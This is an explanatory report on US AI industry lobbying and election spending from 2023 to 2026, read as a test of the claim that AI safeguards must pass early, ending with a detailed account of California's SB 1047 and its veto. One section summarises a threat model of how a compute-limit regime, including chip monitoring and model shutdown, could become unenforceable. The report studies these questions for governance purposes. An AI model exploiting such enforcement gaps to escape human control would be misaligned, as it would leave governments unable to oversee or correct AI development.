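# AI industry political mobilization, 2023 to 2026, as a test of the closing-window argument

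## What is the closing-window argument, and what would count for or against it?

The closing-window argument is the claim that safeguards on artificial intelligence (AI) must come early, because those whom AI makes rich and powerful will later be able to block them. A safeguard here is a binding rule that keeps people or governments able to oversee, limit or correct AI development and use. Safeguards range from mild ones, such as a duty to report dangerous incidents, to much stronger ones, such as a government power to stop the release of a model.

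The United States between 2023 and 2026 provides a first substantial record for checking the claim. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. States then passed their own laws, while the US Senate rejected a proposal to suspend such laws and the president signed executive orders against them. AI money later went into the 2026 elections, and by the end of that year Congress had new federal bills before it. AI companies disagreed throughout, and the industry funded both sides of several fights. If the closing-window argument is right, supporters of safeguards should have been losing leverage over those years, meaning the ability to get safeguards enacted, enforced and kept.

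### The argument and where it comes from

In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI concentrates wealth and influence in those who build, own or control it.
2. Those who gain will oppose limits on the source of their gains.
3. Their power to block limits grows faster than other people's power to enact them.
4. So delay lowers the chance that safeguards pass and survive.

In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher argues that citizens must change how they are governed before strong AI arrives, or they "may not have any power left" to fix problems afterwards. Fisher worries mainly about a leader who uses automation to seize power, a more extreme danger than effective corporate lobbying.

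*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the mechanisms behind the premises. It starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people tolerably well because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives citizens some bargaining power even between elections. If AI replaces human labour, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to look after its voters. The paper compares this to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and can act more independently of their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them.

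The part of their account most relevant to lawmaking is a feedback loop in which companies that profit from replacing people with AI use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and friendlier policy then brings them more wealth and influence. Ordinary commercial incentives are enough to drive this loop without any conspiracy. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI companies already have reason to resist some regulation to protect future profits. They cite as a precedent the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence both governments and culture.

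They expect limits on AI to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and because countries that decline to adopt the rule may pull ahead economically. This complicates any use of their work as a case for hurrying, since blocking power, if it keeps growing, can also undo whatever passed early. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, raises the same difficulty, noting that people in authority might remove protections others had put in place once those protections became inconvenient.

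Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the "frontier developers" that train the most capable AI models, gives some figures for the premise about wealth in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of US GDP. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already held roughly $700 billion. Amodei adds that most of AI's economic impact is still to come, so the comparison shows how concentrated wealth already is rather than how AI affects it. He forecasts AI and chip companies worth around $30 trillion and personal fortunes in the trillions. He calls the political result a "trap" because so much money is at stake that even the simplest restraints struggle to pass. Amodei has a stake in this debate, since Anthropic is a major funder of Public First, a political network that backs candidates who favour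 stronger safeguards.

Some of the premises are more secure than others. AI could plausibly concentrate wealth, but extreme concentration depends on how far the technology goes. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), by the economist Carvalho, treats a radical concentration of the world economy that breaks democratic institutions as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome with very bad consequences. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios such as Kulveit's, notes that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted technical progress.

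The premise that winners will oppose limits is too simple, because winners do not all take the same position. Amodei's later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists three state transparency laws that Anthropic supported, in California, New York and Illinois. A company may want a rule because it already complies, because the rule also binds its rivals, or because it believes the rule is needed.

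The closing-window argument depends mostly on the premise that blocking power grows faster than enacting power. Kulveit and colleagues support this premise with mechanisms and historical analogies rather than measurements. It is also the premise that a few years of American politics can help test.

Scholars of technology made a version of this argument long before the current AI boom. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote in 1980 that people have the most latitude when a technology first appears, and that equipment, investment and habit then fix their choices. But at the start nobody quite knows what to regulate, because the effects of a technology are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei gives this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, as a reason why Anthropic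 settled on transparency rules as the right approach in the early years. A stricter law written before the evidence was available might have imposed pointless duties on companies while missing the real dangers.

Winter and Bullock, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, take a middle course in *Radical Optionality*. They warn that the "decisive window" will probably have closed if governments start building capacity only once the risks are unmistakable. But they want governments to start early on the ability to regulate well, such as expertise and institutions, and Bullock (2026) advises against over-regulation in the short term. So even people who agree that a window is closing disagree about what governments should do before it closes.

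### A political window and a technical one

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks a narrower question, which is whether major governments could still impose sufficient restrictions if they came to believe that further frontier AI development posed unacceptable risks. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the *Summary* (2026) of its governance research, MIRI says the only acceptable path is for humanity to build an "off switch" for AI development and then probably use it. Barnett's question is therefore about a much stronger measure than anything most American legislators have debated.

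Under the restraint Barnett has in mind, states would prohibit training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power, or compute. To enforce the limit, they would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as they leave the factory, restrict research that lets developers do more with less compute, and check one another's compliance. Barnett then lists fifteen ways such a regime could become difficult or impossible, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

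| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance | Subversion of chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | None |
| Training limits | None | Training spread across many small clusters; failure of research restrictions | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and heavier use of compute when models run |
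| Dangerous models | None | None | Development of catastrophically dangerous models; their release; release of autonomous models |
| Political feasibility | AI company influence; states refusing verification; weak deterrence and enforcement | Society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | None |

Algorithmic progress is one reason some of these ratings are so bleak. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, and the estimates Barnett cites for this reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At the low end, a model that needs 10,000 chips to train today would need about 40 of the same chips after five years. At the high end, it would need about three after two years. A government can find a building with 10,000 chips but has little hope of finding every set of three, and it can't reverse this progress by law once people know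 the techniques.

Dangerous models raise a similar problem, because nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy of a model is gone. A finished model is a file, about one terabyte for the leading open models, and it runs on a few chips even if training it took 100,000. Ordinary training leaves copies on many machines.

Barnett places company influence at the reversible end of his scale, even though he expects AI companies to gain economic and political power, to lobby against restraint as they already lobby against regulation, and perhaps to use their own systems to persuade the public. This rating seems reasonable, since American governments did eventually curb the railways, the oil trusts and the tobacco companies. But the ratings are one researcher's judgements, and the pathways he rates affect each other. In his chart, company influence worsens society's dependence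 on AI, which in turn worsens company influence. He rates dependence as difficult to reverse, so he may somewhat overstate how reversible company influence is.

The table suggests that two windows could close. The political window lasts while supporters of safeguards have enough leverage to pass them. The technical window lasts while a safeguard, once passed, would still work. Five of the technical obstacles on Barnett's list are almost impossible to reverse, but none of the political ones are. If the public later turned decisively against AI companies, it could win every vote and still be too late, because the dangerous model was already on thousands of hard drives.

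American legislative fights provide evidence about the political window but little about the technical one, and Barnett warns that nobody can currently identify a point of no return before passing it. He also says that his analysis applies less directly to regimes based on legal liability or company reporting, which make up a good part of what American states have considered. A duty to publish safety tests still works when training gets cheaper, although a compute threshold that decides who must comply can become outdated. Still, states can require some of his recommended first steps, including mandatory reporting of capabilities and incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

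### The rival view

A growing industry also attracts opposition. As AI reaches more workplaces and towns, more people have reason to fear it, and politicians notice. On this view, leverage over the industry can grow along with the threat it poses.

Amodei has argued both sides within a year. In January 2026 he wrote of the trap and described the public backlash against AI as a possible corrective that was still unfocused and had not yet changed policy. In a later essay he saw "a unique window of opportunity", mainly because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, had made the risks hard to deny, and because a "remarkable public backlash" had left policymakers unusually open to action. Amodei had a legislative proposal to promote, and openness to action is far short of passing a law. Still, his shift shows how quickly a well-placed observer could change his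 assessment of the same political system.

A stronger form of the rival view is that a sudden shift will come. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a story common among people who work on AI safety: the danger becomes obvious, the government "wakes up", and proposals that once seemed hopeless, such as a treaty with China, become respectable almost overnight. 80,000 Hours offers a less dramatic reason for hope, which is that voters, civil society and the media hold power now and will try hard to keep it if they can tell what is happening. It adds that most powerful people outside the leading AI companies also stand to lose if a small group gets far ahead of everyone else.

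Both views predict that the industry's wealth will grow, but they differ on how that growth will affect everyone else, and in particular on whether salience, the degree to which voters notice and care about an issue, can offset money. Both could also be right, one after the other. Backlash works through votes, strikes, taxes and purchases as long as governments and companies still need the people behind them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will remove that need. Americans still had all of these sources of power between 2023 and 2026, so the period is limited evidence about a later one in which they might not.

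### How a safeguard becomes law in the United States

A federal bill must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate in identical form. Committees can block it by not voting on it, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Each of these stages is a veto point, where one person or body can stop a proposal. State lawmaking works in broadly the same way, with a governor in the president's role.

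States can legislate without permission from Congress, and they have wide powers over public safety, consumer protection and the conduct of companies that do business within their borders. The Constitution sets some limits, for example by protecting speech and barring undue burdens on trade between states. Federal law can also displace state law on the same matter, which is called preemption. Congress can replace state rules with a national standard or remove them without a replacement. In these debates, a moratorium is a ban of fixed length on passing or enforcing state AI laws. An executive order is weaker than an act of Congress because it directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law by itself.

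Veto points matter for the premise about blocking power because opponents of a new safeguard need to win at only one, while its supporters must get past them all. This advantage is not specific to AI, and it belongs to whoever defends existing law. Once a state has enacted a safeguard, a company that wants Congress to remove it must get a preemption bill past the same veto points. That is probably the best argument for acting early, since it doesn't depend on a forecast about AI.

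Money enters politics through lobbying and elections. Federal law caps what a person may give to a candidate for Congress and bars companies from giving to candidates directly. A super PAC, however, is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, including money from companies, as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It uses the money to buy advertising for or against them. Its spending against one legislator can also influence others who see the result.

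### Five indicators

Almost any single event can be made to fit either view after the fact. A veto, for example, can be read as proof of capture or as the provocation that led to the next law. It therefore helps to set out what each view predicts before looking at the record.

| Indicator | If the window is closing | If opposition grows with the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Industry resources | Spending against safeguards rises, and their supporters fall further behind | Spending rises on both sides, and the gap narrows |
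| Who wins contested decisions | Opponents of safeguards win a growing share of votes, vetoes and court cases | Opponents lose more often, even as they spend more |
| Strictness of what passes | Later laws cover fewer companies, demand less and carry lighter penalties | Later laws demand more and add outside checks |
| Political cost of supporting safeguards | Supporters lose seats, or go quiet to avoid a fight | Support costs little, or wins votes |
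| Durability of enacted rules | Repeal, preemption, court rulings or weak enforcement undo them | They survive attack, and legislatures build on them |

Industry resources are the easiest of these to count but the least informative, because the totals would rise under either view. The useful evidence is the gap between the two sides and whether the money changes anything. A single total for "AI spending" would be misleading, because some of the largest sums supporting safeguards also come from an AI company.

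Wins and losses are better evidence, but a tally of votes misses bills that nobody introduced. Leach studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. In Leach's account, they helped set the terms of the discussion, in which alternative approaches to governance appeared as anything from infeasible to anti-American. This kind of influence comes before any vote, so the industry's visible defeats would make it look weaker than it is.

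Laws that only require companies to do what they already do could keep passing even as the window closes. Measuring how strict the laws are partly solves this problem. Strictness covers whom a law binds, what it requires, who checks compliance and what the penalties are. Each law has to be compared with what its supporters first proposed as well as with earlier laws, because a bill can pass easily once its sponsors have removed everything that anyone objected to.

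It is harder to tell how much supporting safeguards hurts politicians, because many things affect elections and a super PAC may choose races its candidate would have won anyway. A better sign may be whether legislators who have seen the advertising still sponsor safeguard bills between elections.

Whether protections last is the closest test of the fear that the powerful will remove them later, but it also takes the longest to observe. In December 2026 it was still too early to tell much about whether the state laws of 2025 and 2026 would last.

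The strongest evidence against the closing-window argument would be an industry that grew much richer and more active while the laws grew stricter and stayed in force. Richer opponents, weaker laws and legislators who fell silent would support it. If resources rose sharply and the other four indicators barely moved, leverage would have stayed roughly steady. That would also count against the premise that blocking power outgrows enacting power, though only mildly over so short a period. Division within the industry complicates all of these readings, because when a safeguard passes with a large developer's help, part of the leverage behind it belongs to that company, which can later change its position.

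## How did AI companies build political influence between 2023 and 2026?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that companies like his could "cause significant harm to the world" and that he wanted regulation. At the time, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had barely begun to lobby in Washington. Three years later each was spending more than $1 million a quarter on lobbying there, and about one in four federal lobbyists worked at least partly on AI.

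### What the companies asked for in 2023

The companies wanted different kinds of regulation. Altman suggested a new federal agency to license the most capable models, which would have required OpenAI to get permission for its strongest ones. He added that no law should hold back smaller companies, open-source models or small-scale research. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. This would have put most of the duties on whoever used a model, for example to screen job applicants. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, seemed to doubt that limits could work, because the algorithms were public and anyone could send the software anywhere.

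All three spoke at the 2023 and 2024 oversight hearings that Leach studied. Leach identifies three assumptions that industry witnesses voiced and senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies building it serve the national interest against China. Altman said that OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer, but Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that caveat. Blumenthal also dismissed a pause in development, saying "I don't think it's going to happen".

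These assumptions prevailed, but the evidence that the industry planted them is weaker. Dally told the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first. Stuart Russell, an academic who had signed an open letter calling for a pause, put the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach classes eight of the 21 witnesses simply as technology industry. Five more had past or partial ties to it, and some of those, such as the former OpenAI employee William Saunders, came as critics. Growing industry money can't explain why the senator in charge had ruled out the strongest safeguard under discussion, because the AI developers' lobbying budgets were still tiny at the time.

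### How much they spent on lobbying

Companies must report their federal lobbying costs every quarter, and several groups compile the reports.

| Company | 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Just under $3m | $1.2m | About $0.3m in 2023 and $1.75m in 2024 |
| Anthropic | $3m to $3.5m | $1.97m | $0.18m in the first quarter of 2024; $1.1m in the last quarter of 2025 |
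| Nvidia | $4.9m | $1.25m | $0.6m to $0.7m in 2024 |
| Microsoft | $9.36m | About $3m | Roughly level |
| Google | $13.1m | $3.57m | Roughly level |
| Meta | $26.29m | Nearly $6m | $5.8m in the third quarter of 2025; $5.9m in the third quarter of 2026 |

The 2025 totals for Meta and OpenAI come from Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, and those for Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Most of the 2026 column comes from *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics. The Google figure in that column comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Issue One gives a higher figure for Alphabet, $5.3 million, probably because it covers more of the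 parent company.

Two entries are estimates. The Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, puts OpenAI's total for 2023 to 2025 at $5.01 million. The amounts shown for 2023 and 2024 are estimated from that total and the roughly 70% rise in OpenAI's spending in 2025. The Anthropic range for 2025 is based on quarterly figures, including those in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

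Nearly all the growth in lobbying spending came from the newcomers, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI almost doubled its spending and Anthropic almost tripled it, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Meta was already the largest spender, and its spending barely changed, based on a comparison of Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) with Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Meta also lobbies on privacy, children's safety, taxes and other issues, so its $26 million did not all go to AI policy.

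Anthropic, the frontier developer most in favour of safeguards, spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in each of the first two quarters of 2026, but not all of that money goes towards promoting safeguards. Legis1, a company that summarises lobbying filings, lists easier permits for data centres among Anthropic's aims.

The six companies spent about $60 million on federal lobbying in 2025, slightly over 1% of the $5.33 billion total recorded in LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*. The pharmaceutical industry, long one of the biggest lobbies in Washington, reported more than $300 million a year in the early 2020s, though this is a rough comparison between a whole industry and six companies. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) describes AI companies as following "Big Oil" and "Big Pharma", but they resemble those industries more in their methods than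 in their lobbying budgets.

Lobbying spending was still rising in late 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61% more in the third quarter than a year before. Its dollar totals are well above those the companies reported, so its growth rate is more useful than its totals.

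### One lobbyist in four

The number of people who lobbied the federal government on AI at least once a year stayed near 1,300 from 2020 to 2022, then rose to 2,210 in 2023, 3,101 in 2024 and 3,570 in 2025, when they made up 26% of all federal lobbyists. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, identified them by searching disclosure forms for artificial intelligence, data centres, autonomous vehicles and related terms.

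The count includes anyone who mentioned AI even once, and most of these people also lobby on other issues. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. That is under 5% of the $2.8 billion in fees that LegiList records for all lobbying firms, so AI is a main source of income for far fewer lobbyists than the count includes.

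Most AI lobbyists do not work for AI developers. The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, had 91 AI lobbyists, ahead of Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Hospitals, retailers, banks and drug companies also lobby on AI. Some of these businesses buy AI and might welcome rules that hold its developers responsible.

Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of AI lobbying relationships in 2025, while unions, universities and advocacy organisations had 18%. Tanglis and O'Grady give this split for only one year, so it doesn't show whether the gap was widening.

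Disclosure forms also leave a lot out. *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, from GAO, the auditing office of Congress, gives the legal definition of a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. Former legislators who only give strategic advice can fall outside that definition. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media 'Unlobbyists' Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) reports that public relations, polling, paid influencers and paid grassroots campaigns are also largely exempt. Federal forms don't cover lobbying in state capitals, where most AI safeguards became law. They list the bills a company lobbied on but don't require it to state which side it took.

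### The channels of influence

Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation towards its own interests. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and remedies officials consider. Thirteen named advocacy, ten named influence over academic research, and nine named information management. The interviews provide informed opinions about how influence works but don't measure how much of it succeeds.

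Direct lobbying is the most visible way AI companies seek political influence. A company's staff or a hired firm meets legislators and officials, explains how a proposal would affect the business, and often suggests alternative wording. Axios reported that in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists met with members of both chambers of Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards.

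Former officials make these meetings easier to get and more useful. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted three OpenAI lobbyists in 2023 and 18 in 2024. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists Tony Samp, a former senior policy adviser to Senator Martin Heinrich, and a bill that Heinrich sponsored. This isn't improper, but few advocacy groups can hire someone who knows a bill's sponsor so well.

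Trade associations let companies share costs and keep their names off unpopular positions. They also bring together rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which both belong to the Data Center Coalition. The coalition's quarterly lobbying spending nearly tripled during 2025, to $360,000. A newer group, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, includes Meta, Microsoft, Google and ExxonMobil and is co-chaired by a former senator and a former representative.

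Some executives can advise the White House directly. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen all sit on its advisory council on AI, according to Issue One. Nvidia also won permission to sell AI chips to China, and lawmakers dropped provisions that would have limited such sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. This is one of the clearer wins in the period, though it's hard to say how much was due to Nvidia's lobbyists, Huang's access or the administration's existing support for exports.

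Agencies also invite public comments when they propose a rule or request information. Anyone may respond, and researchers have worried that companies could swamp officials with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments about 40 federal AI proposals and requests. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers conclude that there is little support for capture through comments alone.

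That is mildly reassuring, but the study measures what went into the process, not what agencies did with it. Tran and colleagues review earlier research that found well-funded commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. A company can also describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, or make its case in a private meeting.

Lawmakers' dependence on company expertise complicates the closing-window argument. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to regulate a technology they don't understand will turn for help to the dominant companies, which have their own interests. If so, early safeguards may be easier to pass but also easier for companies to shape. Building expertise inside government first would reduce that risk but delay the safeguards.

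Companies also fund research and advocacy. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon all support the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, according to a disclosure in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023). That paper, which Brookings published, still suggested that governments might need to regulate the leading developers like public utilities, so donors evidently did not dictate its conclusions. Funding may do more to keep researchers from taking up certain questions, which is much harder to observe.

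### Where the companies divided

AI companies split most sharply over state laws. Anthropic backed several, while OpenAI's lobbying aims included light federal rules and avoiding a patchwork of state ones, according to Legis1's summary of its filings. The same disagreement shows up in election spending. OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a super PAC network opposed to Public First. A developer can consistently support a state safeguard and later a federal law that preempts it, provided the federal law is at least as strict.

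Companies disagree about liability depending on their place in the supply chain. Developers gain from rules like those IBM proposed in 2023, which focus on how customers use a model. A hospital or bank that buys the model would rather share the legal risk with the developer.

AI companies are also divided over open weights. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can run the model. Meta released its Llama 2 weights for free commercial use in 2023, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept the weights of their leading models private. A duty to monitor or withdraw a dangerous model is practical for a company that runs it on its own servers, but close to impossible to meet once thousands of people have copies. Vipra and Korinek saw merit on both sides, since open models reduce the concentration of power but make misuse easier.

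Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about chip exports. Nvidia wants to sell to China, while Anthropic's chief executive has argued that China should not get advanced chips. The developers mostly agree on data centres because all of them need more electricity and computing power.

Critics see self-interest in Anthropic's position too. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reports that some lawmakers suspect it of using safety to shut out competitors. Vipra and Korinek warned in 2023 that leading developers might lobby strategically against new entrants. The suspicion is more plausible for an expensive licence, which could keep a start-up out of the market, than for a reporting duty limited to the largest developers, which applies to Anthropic but spares most of its smaller rivals.

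## Why was California's SB 1047 vetoed in 2024?

The split between AI companies over state laws first became a major conflict in California. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to reduce the risk of catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models. Both chambers passed it by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom officially objected that the bill singled out models by their size. His remarks earlier that month suggest that he was at least as worried about California losing its lead in AI. Much of the industry had encouraged that worry throughout the summer.

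### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and more than $100 million worth of computing power. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the thresholds for operations, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation. A model that a start-up trained from scratch for $20 million would not have been covered, however capable it was.

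The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included crimes on the same scale by a model acting with little human supervision. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

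Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down promptly. The shutdown duty applied to training and to every copy the developer controlled, but not to copies of released weights on other people's machines. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. It could choose most of the details but had to follow the protocol and publish a redacted copy.

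Before release, the developer had to test the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. No official had to approve the release, so the bill was less strict than the federal licensing that Sam Altman had suggested to senators a year earlier.

Several provisions would have let outsiders check on developers. From 2026, an independent auditor would have reviewed each developer's compliance every year, and a senior executive would have signed an annual statement to the attorney general. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights. Companies renting out very large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model. The bill would also have protected employees from retaliation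 for taking concerns to the attorney general or the labour commissioner, even about models too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

The attorney general would have enforced the bill, and could have sued for damages or asked a court to stop a violation. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could also have fined the developer up to 10% of the cost of the compute used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, the maximum fine would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Those sums are modest for the largest developers, which probably had more to fear from damages claims after a disaster.

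### Who got the bill changed

Wiener had narrowed the bill before the main dispute over it. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* reports that June amendments limited it to very large models and addressed open-source developers' objections to the shutdown rule. The largest changes came on 15 August. Calvin describes them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

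| Earlier version | Final version | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties possible for unsafe practices before any harm | Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic |
| A new Frontier Model Division to oversee developers | An existing agency and a nine-member board take over some of its duties | Anthropic, and others worried about bureaucracy |
| Developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury | Developers sign a statement, with no new criminal liability | Industry critics |
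| No permanent cost floor for people who fine-tune existing models | No duties for anyone who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning | Open-source developers |
| Uniform price lists for developers and cloud providers | Requirement dropped | Start-ups and larger companies |

Wiener also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. A few of the August changes made the bill stricter. Developers would have to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, and auditors would have to follow binding rules.

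Anthropic had the most visible influence on the final text. It asked a leading Assembly member for changes in a July letter, and described the amended bill as halfway between its own version and the original. It failed to remove the rules on cloud customers, lengthen the deadline for reporting incidents, narrow the whistleblower protections or eliminate all enforcement before harm occurred. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices until after a catastrophe, but the enrolled text still allowed the attorney general to request a court order beforehand.

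The amendments satisfied few critics. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that they seemed "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers (*This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024). Gary Marcus, a scientist who wanted tougher rules, thought the bill was so watered down that its value was mainly symbolic, according to KQED's *California Blinks*.

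### The votes

The bill passed both houses of the legislature by wide margins. All three Senate committees approved it without a vote against, and the full Senate passed it by 32 to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly approved the amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, with 15 members not voting. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

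Senate votes against the bill rose from one to nine over the summer, even though the bill had become milder. Support fell by only two votes, so most of the new opponents must have been senators who had not voted in May. The campaign against the bill changed few supporters' minds, but it made opposition more respectable.

### The fight over the bill

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener dated 21 August. It argued that federal agencies should handle biological and nuclear risks as matters of national security, that states would compete with those agencies for scarce experts, and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. It accepted that states could deal with deepfakes and biased hiring. OpenAI's preference for federal rules was consistent with what Altman had told the Senate in 2023. However, the bills in Congress that it endorsed would have supported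 a federal safety institute, research computing and AI education, and none would have placed duties like SB 1047's on OpenAI.

On the same day, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it was "not certain of this". It thought companies like itself could comply, and that the law would stop developers from misleading the public about their safety practices. It agreed with OpenAI that federal action might be best in theory, but it thought models might allow serious misuse within one to three years and doubted that Congress would act "in the necessary window of time". This is an argument for acting early, but it is based on how soon the danger might arrive, not on companies becoming too powerful to regulate.

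Meta and Google also objected. Meta, which gives away the weights of its Llama models, said the bill would harm open-source development, and its state policy manager called the legislation "a really hard bill to red line and fix". Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shared the concern about open source despite having much less at stake than Meta. Its president, Mark Surman, said Mozilla wanted AI regulation, but told Roll Call that the bill would make people responsible for everything others later built on their work.

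Venture capitalists ran the most aggressive campaign against the bill. Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan of the start-up funder Y Combinator and Ron Conway, a longstanding San Francisco political donor, all fought it (*Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, 2024). Some opponents misdescribed the bill. Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software, but the perjury clause in earlier versions concerned false statements to the state. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found similar errors about the shutdown rule and which developers the bill covered. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) still objected to "unrealistic guarantees" in its 6 September letter asking for a veto, three weeks after Wiener had adopted the ordinary standard of reasonable care.

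Opposition from Democrats in Congress probably hurt the bill more than the companies' own letters did. On 15 August eight House Democrats from California, including Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, took the unusual step of urging Newsom to veto a state bill that had not yet passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, then called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Pirate Wires reports that lawmakers came out against the bill after behind-the-scenes work by Silicon Valley executives. Their statements were therefore not entirely independent of the industry's campaign, though their objections may still have been sincere.

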